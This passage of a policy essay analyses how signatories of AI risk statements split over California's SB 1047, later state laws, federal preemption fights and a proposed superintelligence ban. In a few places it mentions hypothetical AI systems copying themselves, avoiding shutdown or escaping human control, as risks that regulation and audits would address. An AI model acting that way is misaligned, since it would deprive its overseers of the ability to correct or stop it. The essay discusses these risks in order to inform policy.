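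The bill's definition of "critical harm" covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage; and equally serious harm from a model acting with little human supervision. People who feared engineered pandemics and people who feared loss of control could therefore both support it. Most of the pause letter signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed would have had less reason to, since the bill did nothing about lost jobs and little about misinformation.

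SB 1047 also contained open wording. It would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid "unreasonable" risks, and two engineers could easily disagree about what that meant for a given model. Unlike the 2023 sentence, though, the bill provided a way to settle such disputes, because it named someone who could take them to court, where a judge would have decided them.

### Where six signatories stood

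Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed the Center for AI Safety's statement as individuals, and no company signed it. In the debate over SB 1047, the AI industry spoke mostly through letters from companies, which may not always match what their chief executives think.

Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig supported the bill. In a letter of 7 August to the governor and legislative leaders, they called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). They pointed out that it did not require developers to get a licence or government permission before training or releasing a model, and that it let companies assess their own risks. They also thought that some catastrophic risks might emerge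 within years, and that voluntary promises would not be enough because companies had too much to gain from cutting corners. Bengio (2024) made a similar case in Fortune a week later, calling the bill a "light touch" first step.

On 21 August Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill (OpenAI, 2024). He said that OpenAI supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely, but that the federal government should regulate the largest models because weapons risks are a matter of national security and state agencies lack the expertise. He also warned that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California.

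Anthropic (2024) wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, on the same day. It had earlier offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and now judged the amended version to be about halfway between the original and its own proposal. Amodei, who signed the letter, thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain, and he did not ask Newsom to sign it. According to ThePrint, he still found some parts "concerning or ambiguous", and Google, which owns DeepMind, had written to Wiener with its own concerns.

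| Signatory of the 2023 sentence | Position on SB 1047 | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | In favour | Severe risks, perhaps within years; voluntary promises are not enough |
| Yoshua Bengio | In favour | The same, and the bill is a light first step |
| Stuart Russell | In favour | The same as in the joint letter |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | OpenAI opposed it; Altman did not sign its letter | Federal responsibility for national security; fear that companies would leave |
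| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Cautiously favourable after amendments, without a clear endorsement | Benefits probably exceed costs; some provisions still unclear |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | No separate position from him or DeepMind; Google expressed concerns | Press coverage gave no detailed reasons for Google |

The two sides were closer on federal regulation than the table suggests. Bengio and colleagues agreed that federal rules would be better "in a perfect world", but did not expect a divided Congress to pass any soon. OpenAI listed three bills in Congress that it had endorsed. By its description, one backed the government's new AI Safety Institute, one gave researchers access to computing resources and one funded worker training. None of these would have forced a developer to test a model or hold it back. The practical question was therefore whether California should act while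 no comparable federal law existed.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Although much of the opposition had argued for federal rules, Newsom (2024) wrote in his message to the state Senate that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He rejected the claim that California has no role in regulating risks to national security, and agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

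Newsom objected to how the bill chose which models to cover. It based this on the cost of a model and the computing power used to train it, so it might miss a small, specialised model that was just as dangerous. It also applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for trivial tasks. He wanted rules based on where people deploy an AI system and whether it makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data.

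Hinton, Newsom and OpenAI could all have endorsed a statement that government should prevent AI catastrophes. They differed over which government should act and what should trigger the duties, both of which a bill has to specify.

### The laws that passed

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, exactly one year later. Wiener wrote this bill too, after experts appointed by Newsom recommended that AI companies be more transparent. SB 53 kept some of SB 1047's duties but dropped the ones that gave the state the most control over a model.

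| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, law since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and developers covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and 100 million dollars in training cost | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | The same |
| Model with an unreasonable risk | No release | No ban on release |
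| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Report of a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of computing power for training, 30% for a repeat | 1 million dollars per violation |

SB 53 still used computing power to decide which models to cover, although Newsom had criticised that approach in his veto. The biggest change was in how much a developer had to do. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 about three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not, but it had asked him to let companies comply by following equivalent federal or European rules, and it reacted fairly warmly once the bill became law.

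Illinois passed its own AI law, SB 315, in 2026. California enacted SB 813 and AB 1405 the same year, and OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly backed both. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state, which could then publish information about them and collect complaints.

The professors who had supported SB 1047 also backed SB 813. Under the early 2025 version, the state would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would have had some protection from lawsuits over injuries and damage. Hinton, Bengio and colleagues, including Russell and Lessig, called it "the most responsive, well-designed model yet" and liked that it could adapt as the technology changed. They were writing about a draft that legislators could still change substantially.

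If the final law kept that exchange, the professors would get outside scrutiny of AI models, and the companies would get more certainty about what a court would hold against them. Both camps could then support the same arrangement for different reasons, as in Sunstein's account, but each would also have made a concession to win the other's support.

### What made agreement possible

The best explanation for the companies' warmer response to SB 53 is that it imposed narrower duties. Anthropic had been lukewarm about an earlier bill with audits, a shutdown requirement and larger penalties, but it endorsed SB 53, which lacked all three. OpenAI's opposition softened at about the same time.

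The companies' interests had also changed. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits developers of the most capable models to write safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They were therefore already doing, or had promised to do, much of what SB 53 required. Once several states began writing AI laws, companies also had a reason to support bills that resembled one another, even as the fight over preemption continued in Washington.

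The growth in AI capabilities since 2024, which Bengio and colleagues had predicted, explains less. It may have persuaded some legislators. But if it had also persuaded the companies that the danger was greater, one would expect them to accept stricter duties than in 2024, and SB 53 was weaker than the 2024 bill.

The laws of 2026 are harder to interpret because SB 813 and AB 1405 concern outside checks, which SB 53 had left out. One test would be to offer the companies the exact duties of SB 1047 again. If they now supported the old bill, their interests or their view of the facts must have changed. If they still opposed it, the newer bills probably succeeded because legislators had asked for less or offered something in return.

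### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their leaders supported particular bills but also funded opposing campaigns. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light, national rules for AI, with more than $100 million. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's.

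In February 2026 Anthropic gave 20 million dollars to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want more safeguards on AI. Public First Action soon clashed with Leading the Future over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future had chosen him as its first target, while a group linked to Public First Action spent money to help him. Meta set up its own political groups to support industry-friendly candidates for state office.

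The donations are evidence about priorities. A company gives up little by endorsing a mild bill, especially one it expects to pass anyway, but 20 million dollars is a real cost even for a large company. Anthropic's donation makes its support for regulation more believable. Brockman's donation is weaker evidence about OpenAI, since a company and its president can want different things, and he may have had other reasons to give.

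The spending also shows how far apart people at the leading companies remained in 2026. Altman and Amodei both signed the same one-sentence statement in 2023, but three years later Altman's colleague and Amodei's company were funding opposite sides of the same congressional race.

### Did the sentence hide a disagreement about remedies?

One explanation of the 2024 split is that the signatories had always wanted different remedies and the statement's open wording hid this. Some evidence supports it. Hendrycks had wanted people who favored different remedies to be able to sign together, and the signatories of the pause letter, also from spring 2023, had very different laws in mind.

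But the six people in the table did not split as this explanation would suggest. In 2023 Altman had called for government licences for the most powerful models, which suggests that he had not wanted weaker rules than Hinton all along. SB 1047 did not require licences, and OpenAI opposed it anyway. He may have wanted licences only from the federal government, which would fit his company's letter, but then the hidden disagreement was mostly about who should regulate, not how strictly.

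The explanation would gain support if signatories with no stake in an AI company had also divided over SB 1047. Hinton, Bengio and Russell all supported the bill, but they are only three of hundreds of signatories, and they chose to write a letter together. Professors who signed the 2023 statement but disliked the bill may have kept quiet.

### Did commercial interest cause the split?

The three academics supported the bill, while the companies opposed it, expressed concerns or hesitated. We would expect this split if people judge a law by how much it would burden them. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill would write into law voluntary promises that the largest AI companies had already made. If so, OpenAI was opposing a legal duty to do roughly what it had promised.

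Wiener also said that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is a little unfair, because Kwon did object to state agencies enforcing safety protocols for weapons risks. But he did not argue that any of the precautions was impossible or useless. Some current and former employees of AI companies also suspected the industry's motives, writing in a June 2024 open letter that these companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in a California State Assembly document.

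Commercial interest doesn't explain everything, though. Anthropic sells similar products to OpenAI's and would have had to obey the same law, yet it came to a different view once legislators accepted many of its amendments. Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, supported SB 1047 although it would probably have applied to his company, xAI. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies also asked Newsom to sign it, even though many of them must have owned shares that the bill could have made less valuable.

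One can always find a self-interested motive for a position on the bill. Anthropic may have wanted rules that would burden less careful competitors more than itself, and Musk may have wanted to slow OpenAI down. These guesses are hard to disprove without internal documents, and self-interest doesn't explain much if it accounts for a company's support as easily as its opposition. It is a better explanation for OpenAI, whose 2024 letter fits poorly with what Altman had said in 2023.

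### Was there a coalition on remedies to break?

A third possibility is that no one broke an agreement in 2024, because the signatories had never agreed on a remedy. The sentence they signed does not propose one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says its staff verified signatories by email or through personal contact, so people could join without discussing a law with one another. OpenAI did not go back on anything Altman had signed when it opposed SB 1047.

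This describes the agreement correctly. It also makes the word "split" slightly misleading, since that implies the signatories had once been united. But in the same press release, Hendrycks called for "guardrails" and new institutions, so a reader could reasonably have expected the signatories to support at least some binding rules. OpenAI's answer, that it wanted those rules from Washington, might well have disappointed such a reader.

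The signatories had not formed a coalition, so OpenAI and Anthropic could disagree with the professors without breaking a promise. That does not explain why each signatory took the position they did. Commercial interest probably played a part in OpenAI's position, while the details of the bill seem to have mattered more to Anthropic.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be a survey of everyone who signed the 2023 sentence, covering whether they had supported SB 1047 and who employed them at the time. If academics had divided about as much as people in industry, that would suggest the sentence had hidden a disagreement about remedies. If nearly all the academics had supported the bill and nearly all the executives had opposed it, commercial interest would look like a much more important factor. Employees of AI companies would be especially informative,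 because they know the technology as well as their executives do but don't have to speak for the company.

Records from before February 2024 would also help, because nobody could have adjusted their views to suit the bill by then. If emails or draft policies from 2023 showed that OpenAI already opposed state regulation while Altman was calling for federal licences, its letter would look consistent with its earlier position. If they showed that OpenAI had no objection to state laws until one might apply to it, its later opposition would be hard to explain without commercial interest.

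A federal bill with the same duties as SB 1047 would most directly test OpenAI's stated reason for opposing the state bill, because the objection to state regulation would no longer apply. OpenAI would then have to support the audits, the shutdown requirement and the penalties, or explain what else was wrong with them.

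## Can people who disagree about AI risk agree on a specific policy?

A federal version of SB 1047 would need support from people who have never worried much about an AI catastrophe and care more about biased software, faked videos or jobs. AI researchers had divided along similar lines years before the statements of 2023. One camp studied the harm that AI systems were already doing, and the other studied what far more capable systems might do later. Members of each camp often thought the other was focused on the wrong problems.

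### A proposal for two camps

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed that the two camps work together through incompletely theorized agreements, in which they would choose policies both wanted without trying to agree on the reasons.

Stix and Maas feared that officials who saw researchers quarrelling in public would start to treat them as rival interest groups. They pointed to nanotechnology, where a 2003 dispute between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left the public with a caricature of the field. The experts who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s did better. They kept to a concrete goal and helped prepare the way for the arms treaty of 1972. (These cases illustrate the argument, but they can't show how often unity pays.)

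The proposal has two preconditions. The disagreement has to look intractable, either because nobody expects a decisive answer soon or because the parties have no time to argue it through. There also has to be an urgent practical problem that both camps want to solve. Stix and Maas admitted that others might dispute both judgements. They suggested four areas where the camps could cooperate:

- Norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse. One researcher might be thinking of fraud and misinformation, another of advanced systems that anyone could copy.

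- International rules on military AI, where activists and lawyers from both camps had already worked together for years.

- Protection of public debate against AI-generated disinformation, since a society needs reliable information to deal with either kind of problem.

- Limits on opaque systems that steer what people see and do. Someone focused on the present may object to surveillance by companies, while someone focused on the future may fear that one generation could impose its values on all later ones.

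They also saw three dangers. The agreement may be brittle, because the parties haven't examined why they agree and can't tell which question will divide them next. It may end debate too early, so that the parties settle for one policy when longer discussion would have led both to prefer another. Or the parties may agree only on a vague principle, such as that developers should be responsible, instead of a policy, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. Stix and Maas called this the "worst-of-both-worlds", because the parties stop arguing about principles and get no policy in return. The one-sentence statement of 2023 is an agreement of this last kind.

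### How stubborn is the disagreement?

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report a Forecasting Research Institute study from April and May 2023 that bears on the first precondition. They recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records in predicting world events. The other eleven were worried specialists, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good.

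For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
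| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap on catastrophe shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Argument explains only part of that fall, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention AI risk had received since GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap very well, since each group could summarise the other's arguments.

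The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants estimated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

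Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, while the sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and AI systems that had visibly tried to gain power. News could therefore change one side's mind about a shared policy without affecting the other's, which could make an agreement brittle.

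This small study took place in the weeks after GPT-4 appeared, and most of the sceptics were general forecasters. It tested a dispute about probabilities, so it is weaker evidence about researchers who think talk of extinction distracts from present harm. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a larger 2022 tournament, four months of discussion also failed to bring specialists and superforecasters much closer. *Why They Disagree*, a later working paper about guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, also finds that divisions over AI persist even though both sides want to avoid a catastrophe. Neither paper repeats the experiment with the much more capable systems of 2026.

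The first precondition therefore seems to have been met, at least in 2023. But people who persistently disagree about the probability of catastrophe can still agree on a law. One sceptic in the study thought there should be "no difference in the policy response" to a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of losing most of humanity.

### The quarrel of 2023

While those forecasters were exchanging arguments, the two camps were quarrelling in public. The pause letter first cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots" because it described the models as stringing words together without understanding them. Nine days after the letter appeared, the paper's four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply. They accused the letter of spreading fear about imaginary digital minds while ignoring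 exploited workers, the taking of other people's data, the flood of synthetic media, and the power of a few companies.

Hostility came from both sides. In May, Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that the concerns of Gebru and her colleagues were less existentially serious than his own.

Yet the reply endorsed some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media. It also called for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data. By Stix and Maas's reasoning, watermarking was an obvious candidate for a joint demand because both groups had already asked for it in writing, but no joint campaign followed.

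The four critics did this because they believed that warnings about superhuman machines were harmful. In their view, the warnings made the companies' products sound more powerful than they were and drew attention away from what the companies were doing. The theory doesn't handle this kind of objection well. Two judges can leave each other's theories of free speech alone with little harm, but for someone who thinks another person's reason does damage, a joint letter that publicizes the reason may do more harm than the watermark does good.

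Nobody had really tried the proposal, so the quarrel is weaker evidence against it than it might seem. The pause letter's organisers asked for a pause, which the critics had not requested, and framed it in terms the critics rejected. A short text about watermarks alone might have fared better.

### The moratorium on state laws

Two years later, people with equally different concerns did act together. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The clause was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and two White House technology advisers supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

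Many opponents defended the states' right to make laws. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* counts 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among them. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the House bill, said nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years and that states should keep their power to respond. CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium from Trump agenda* (2025) reported that she threatened to vote against the whole bill if the clause stayed in.

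Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, described the issue as children and local communities against "Big Tech billionaires" in a statement quoted in Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Some Republicans feared job losses and more deepfakes, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, spoke up for creators as well as children. Her state, home to much of the country-music industry, had recently passed a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices.

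People worried about catastrophic risk also objected. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in the New York Times that AI was changing too fast for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which would leave the country with neither state laws nor a national policy. Some senators worried mainly about broadband grants rather than AI, because the Senate's version used the grants to pressure states. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) notes that Republicans disliked the risk to that money.

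Senator Ted Cruz, the clause's main sponsor, nearly divided them by agreeing with Blackburn to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt certain state laws. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, replied that this did "nothing to protect kids or consumers" and gave technology companies a new shield against lawsuits, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole clause. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

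The 99-1 margin exaggerates the strength of the opposition. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that Cruz himself voted to remove the clause, and once his compromise had failed, the clause's other supporters had little to gain by defending it. The short-lived deal with Blackburn is more informative about the coalition, because it showed that opponents could try to break the coalition up by exempting the laws that mattered most to one member at a time.

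### Preemption after the vote

Supporters of preemption, a federal law that prevents states from making or enforcing their own rules, tried again that autumn to pass it through the annual defence bill. Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors resisted, and in early December House Republican leaders stopped trying to include it in the bill (Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise: No AI Moratorium in National Defense Authorization Act* (2025)).

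On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, Gavin Newsom and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon all attacked it (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Only Congress can preempt state laws, and the order asked for a legislative proposal that would spare those on child safety (Roll Call, *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard*, 2026). The White House and House Republican leaders then hoped to attach preemption to a package of bills on children's safety online (PYMNTS, *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*). Like the Blackburn deal, both plans offered people worried about children a reason to stop opposing preemption.

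Neither had produced a federal statute by late November 2026, but pressure from Washington may still have influenced state law. Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Musk's xAI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new law dropped important testing requirements.

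In June, two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, offered a more serious bargain. Their 269-page draft would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and admit licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to a million dollars a day. The auditors would have had full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In exchange, states would have lost, for three years, the power to regulate how developers build AI models, though not how people use them.

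The bargain would have affected the two camps differently. Trahan's office named two California laws that the draft would override at least in part, one on publishing summaries of training data and the other on watermarks. These resemble measures requested in the 2023 "Stochastic Parrots" statement. People worried about catastrophe would also have lost some state laws, but gained national audits.

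Groups focused on AI safety turned the offer down anyway. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed preemption, partly because states had done more for child safety and consumers. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake". According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), unions and consumer advocates rejected the draft within hours. The coalition held, perhaps because the safety groups were loyal to their allies, or perhaps because they thought the federal rules were too weak to justify accepting preemption.

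The sponsors then split up their draft and, on 23 July, introduced its safety rules separately as the FRONTIER Act. The act would stop states from adding new duties for developers, but only in three areas: transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reports. This version drew more support, and Trahan's office quoted nine organisations that praised it. Fathom, a non-profit that supports independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to act earlier when a developer's safeguards had gaps.

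Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November 2026 elections, effective in January. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not yet agreed to her changes and that she might go ahead without him.

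At a panel in Washington on 1 December, a Republican legislator from Utah, the head of a technology trade group and the head of EPIC all agreed that AI needed more oversight. They disagreed about who should provide it, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The trade group wanted one national standard, EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, and the legislator wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

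### Common ground between two forecasts

Researchers with opposing views of AI have also tried to write down what they would both support. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people at everything. The same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", which predicts that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, explains why a middle ground is hard to find, and AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six of their theses.

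At a two-day workshop in July 2025, some of these researchers looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. In November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues listed eleven points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

Five of them are forecasts. AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. AI systems will probably soon match experts on most existing benchmarks. In 2029, they may still fail at everyday tasks such as booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

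The other six concern what people should do.

| Point of agreement | What a legislator would still have to decide |
|---|---|
| Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | How much power such a system may have |
| Today's AI systems must not control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres, on their own | Which systems count as critical |
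| Developers should disclose their safety measures, auditors should test models during and after training, and whistleblowers and independent researchers need protection | Which developers, which auditors and what penalties |
| Governments need the expertise to track and evaluate AI | Which agency, and with what budget |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Almost everything, since this is closer to an attitude than a policy |
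| A secret, rapid rise in AI capabilities would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one | What companies must report, how often and to whom |

The points about disclosure and auditing come closest to what Stix and Maas had in mind. Kokotajlo can want audits because an AI system may soon escape human control, and Narayanan because people manage ordinary technologies better when they understand them. But their reasons affect how much they expect from safeguards. According to the Asterisk essay, Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to manage AI in large part through mechanisms other than alignment, while the "AI 2027" group expects those mechanisms to fail once systems become superhuman.

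The FRONTIER Act also includes disclosure and outside audits. In September 2026, the Democratic congressman Sam Liccardo said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported these measures (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But the eleven points don't specify whether Washington or the states should make the rules. That question had already divided OpenAI from the professors in 2024, and it held up the coalition over preemption. Experts can therefore agree on a remedy in some detail without addressing the question legislators find hardest.

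### Is it easier to block a measure than to write one?

On the record so far, blocking a policy looks easier than passing one. Opponents of preemption kept it out of two major bills within six months. As of mid-September 2026, neither the FRONTIER Act nor any of the eleven related bills that had cleared a House committee had reached a vote of the full House.

Opponents of the moratorium could agree partly because they only had to support removing a clause. A parent, a trade unionist and someone afraid of extinction could all do so without giving anything up, because each could go back to a state capital and ask for a different law. They agreed that states should be able to make the rules without settling what the rules should be. Anyone drafting a federal law has to choose those rules, and any choice may disappoint some of the people who helped defeat the moratorium.

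Congress also makes it easier for any coalition to block a bill than to pass one. A bill has to get through committees, both chambers and the president's office, and its opponents need to stop it only once. Technology companies were fairly united in demanding a single national standard, and they still failed to get it. So the slow progress of the FRONTIER Act may be due more to Congress than to the differences among its supporters. State legislatures are smaller and often move faster, and California, New York and Illinois passed safety laws.

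The victories may have had a downside of the kind Stix and Maas described. Someone whose main fear is a catastrophe might do well to accept preemption in return for strict audits of every major developer. But once a coalition has united around opposing preemption, its members have less reason to explore that trade, and anyone who does may look like a traitor.

Floor preemption would let the coalition write a law while keeping much of what made blocking easy, because its members could accept the federal rules without losing stricter ones in their own states. Companies that want a single set of rules would gain much less from it. Even if Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress, they would need either the signature of a president who has asked for one federal standard or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

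Trahan's proposal would also need someone to compare state and federal laws. Suppose a state requires developers to report accidents within a day but doesn't require audits, while the federal law requires audits but gives developers two weeks to report. Someone who wants the public warned quickly could consider the state law more protective, while someone who wants to catch dangerous models before release could prefer the federal one. If the bill didn't say how to compare them, a court would have to decide, and people who worked together to defeat the moratorium might file briefs on opposite sides.

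## What would a prohibition on superintelligence have to specify?

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is a single 30-word sentence calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support. Nobody could enforce that sentence as it stands, but others have since tried to write enforceable rules. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe a worldwide prohibition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which they presented to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. In September 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States.

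### Who signed, and why

Zvi counted 32,214 signatures shortly after the statement launched, and the total is presumably higher by now. The names near the top come from groups that seldom agree. They include the AI scientists Bengio, Hinton and Russell, as well as Steve Bannon, Susan Rice (President Obama's national security adviser), one of the Pope's advisers on AI, several evangelical leaders and some actors.

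The signatories' comments in the Institute's announcement show how much their reasons differ. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design AI that cannot harm people, whether through misalignment or malicious use. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears for the "operating system of human civilization". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, calls building superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, compares the technology's lethality to humanity's own and wants nobody to release it until they know it cannot escape human control. The announcement doesn't quote Bannon or Rice, so it doesn't show why they signed.

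Most of these reasons could support the same prohibition, but some signatories seem to have different prohibitions in mind. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complains about AI that grooms children and makes money from advertisements, and says this is what the big companies mean by "superintelligence". Wolfsthal writes about AGI, which most people would expect to arrive before superintelligence.

They also differ on whether the prohibition should ever end. Bengio speaks of advancing safely "toward superintelligence", so he could support lifting the ban once the science was good enough. Moore thinks the machines are "completely unnecessary", and proof of safety would not address that objection. Both could sign because the ban is "not lifted before" two conditions hold, which sets the earliest point at which anyone may lift it but doesn't require anyone to.

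### The five phrases

Besides choosing between Russell's safety requirement and Tegmark's ban, a drafter would have to decide where the prohibition applies. Congress could pass a criminal law that binds OpenAI, but it has no such power over DeepSeek, a developer in China. For a worldwide prohibition, governments would have to negotiate the terms and find a way to deal with any government that refused to join.

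**Development.** No single act produces a superintelligence. One researcher might publish a better training method, a company might train a model with it, and engineers might later let the model improve its own software. The broadest reading of "development" covers all three, while the narrowest covers only the final step. Zvi reads the statement as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of being the "proximate cause" of superintelligence. That would permit most research, but someone would have to estimate the chance before the work starts, and a developer with a billion dollars at stake may estimate it lower than a regulator would.

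**Superintelligence.** Drafters would have to choose the cognitive tasks for the comparison with humans and decide how many failures the preamble's "essentially all" allows. On a strict reading, a system that beat every mathematician and every lawyer but could not reliably book a flight would not yet be superintelligent. People who fear loss of control might think the prohibition should cover it anyway. The word has also become less useful as a label. In September 2026, President Trump told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

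**Broad scientific consensus.** Whether a consensus exists depends on who votes and on what question. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which researchers at leading AI conferences considered what would happen if AI came to outperform people at every task. Of these, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The other 62 per cent presumably gave a lower chance, but they did not necessarily think AI would be safe, since the group would include anyone who answered 9 per cent. Field found that experts who knew about scalable oversight had less faith in switching AI off, so a panel of safety specialists might well be more cautious than the conference researchers. The statement has no rule for choosing between the two groups.

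**Strong public buy-in.** The Institute released the statement with a poll of Americans, in which 64 per cent said nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported the unregulated status quo. The announcement paraphrases the questions, and their exact wording could matter a good deal. It is easy to agree to wait until something is safe, but people might answer differently if the question mentioned slower medical research or a Chinese lead.

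Tegmark's claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" needs even more care, because the figure seems to include everyone who did not choose the status quo, some of whom may have had no opinion.

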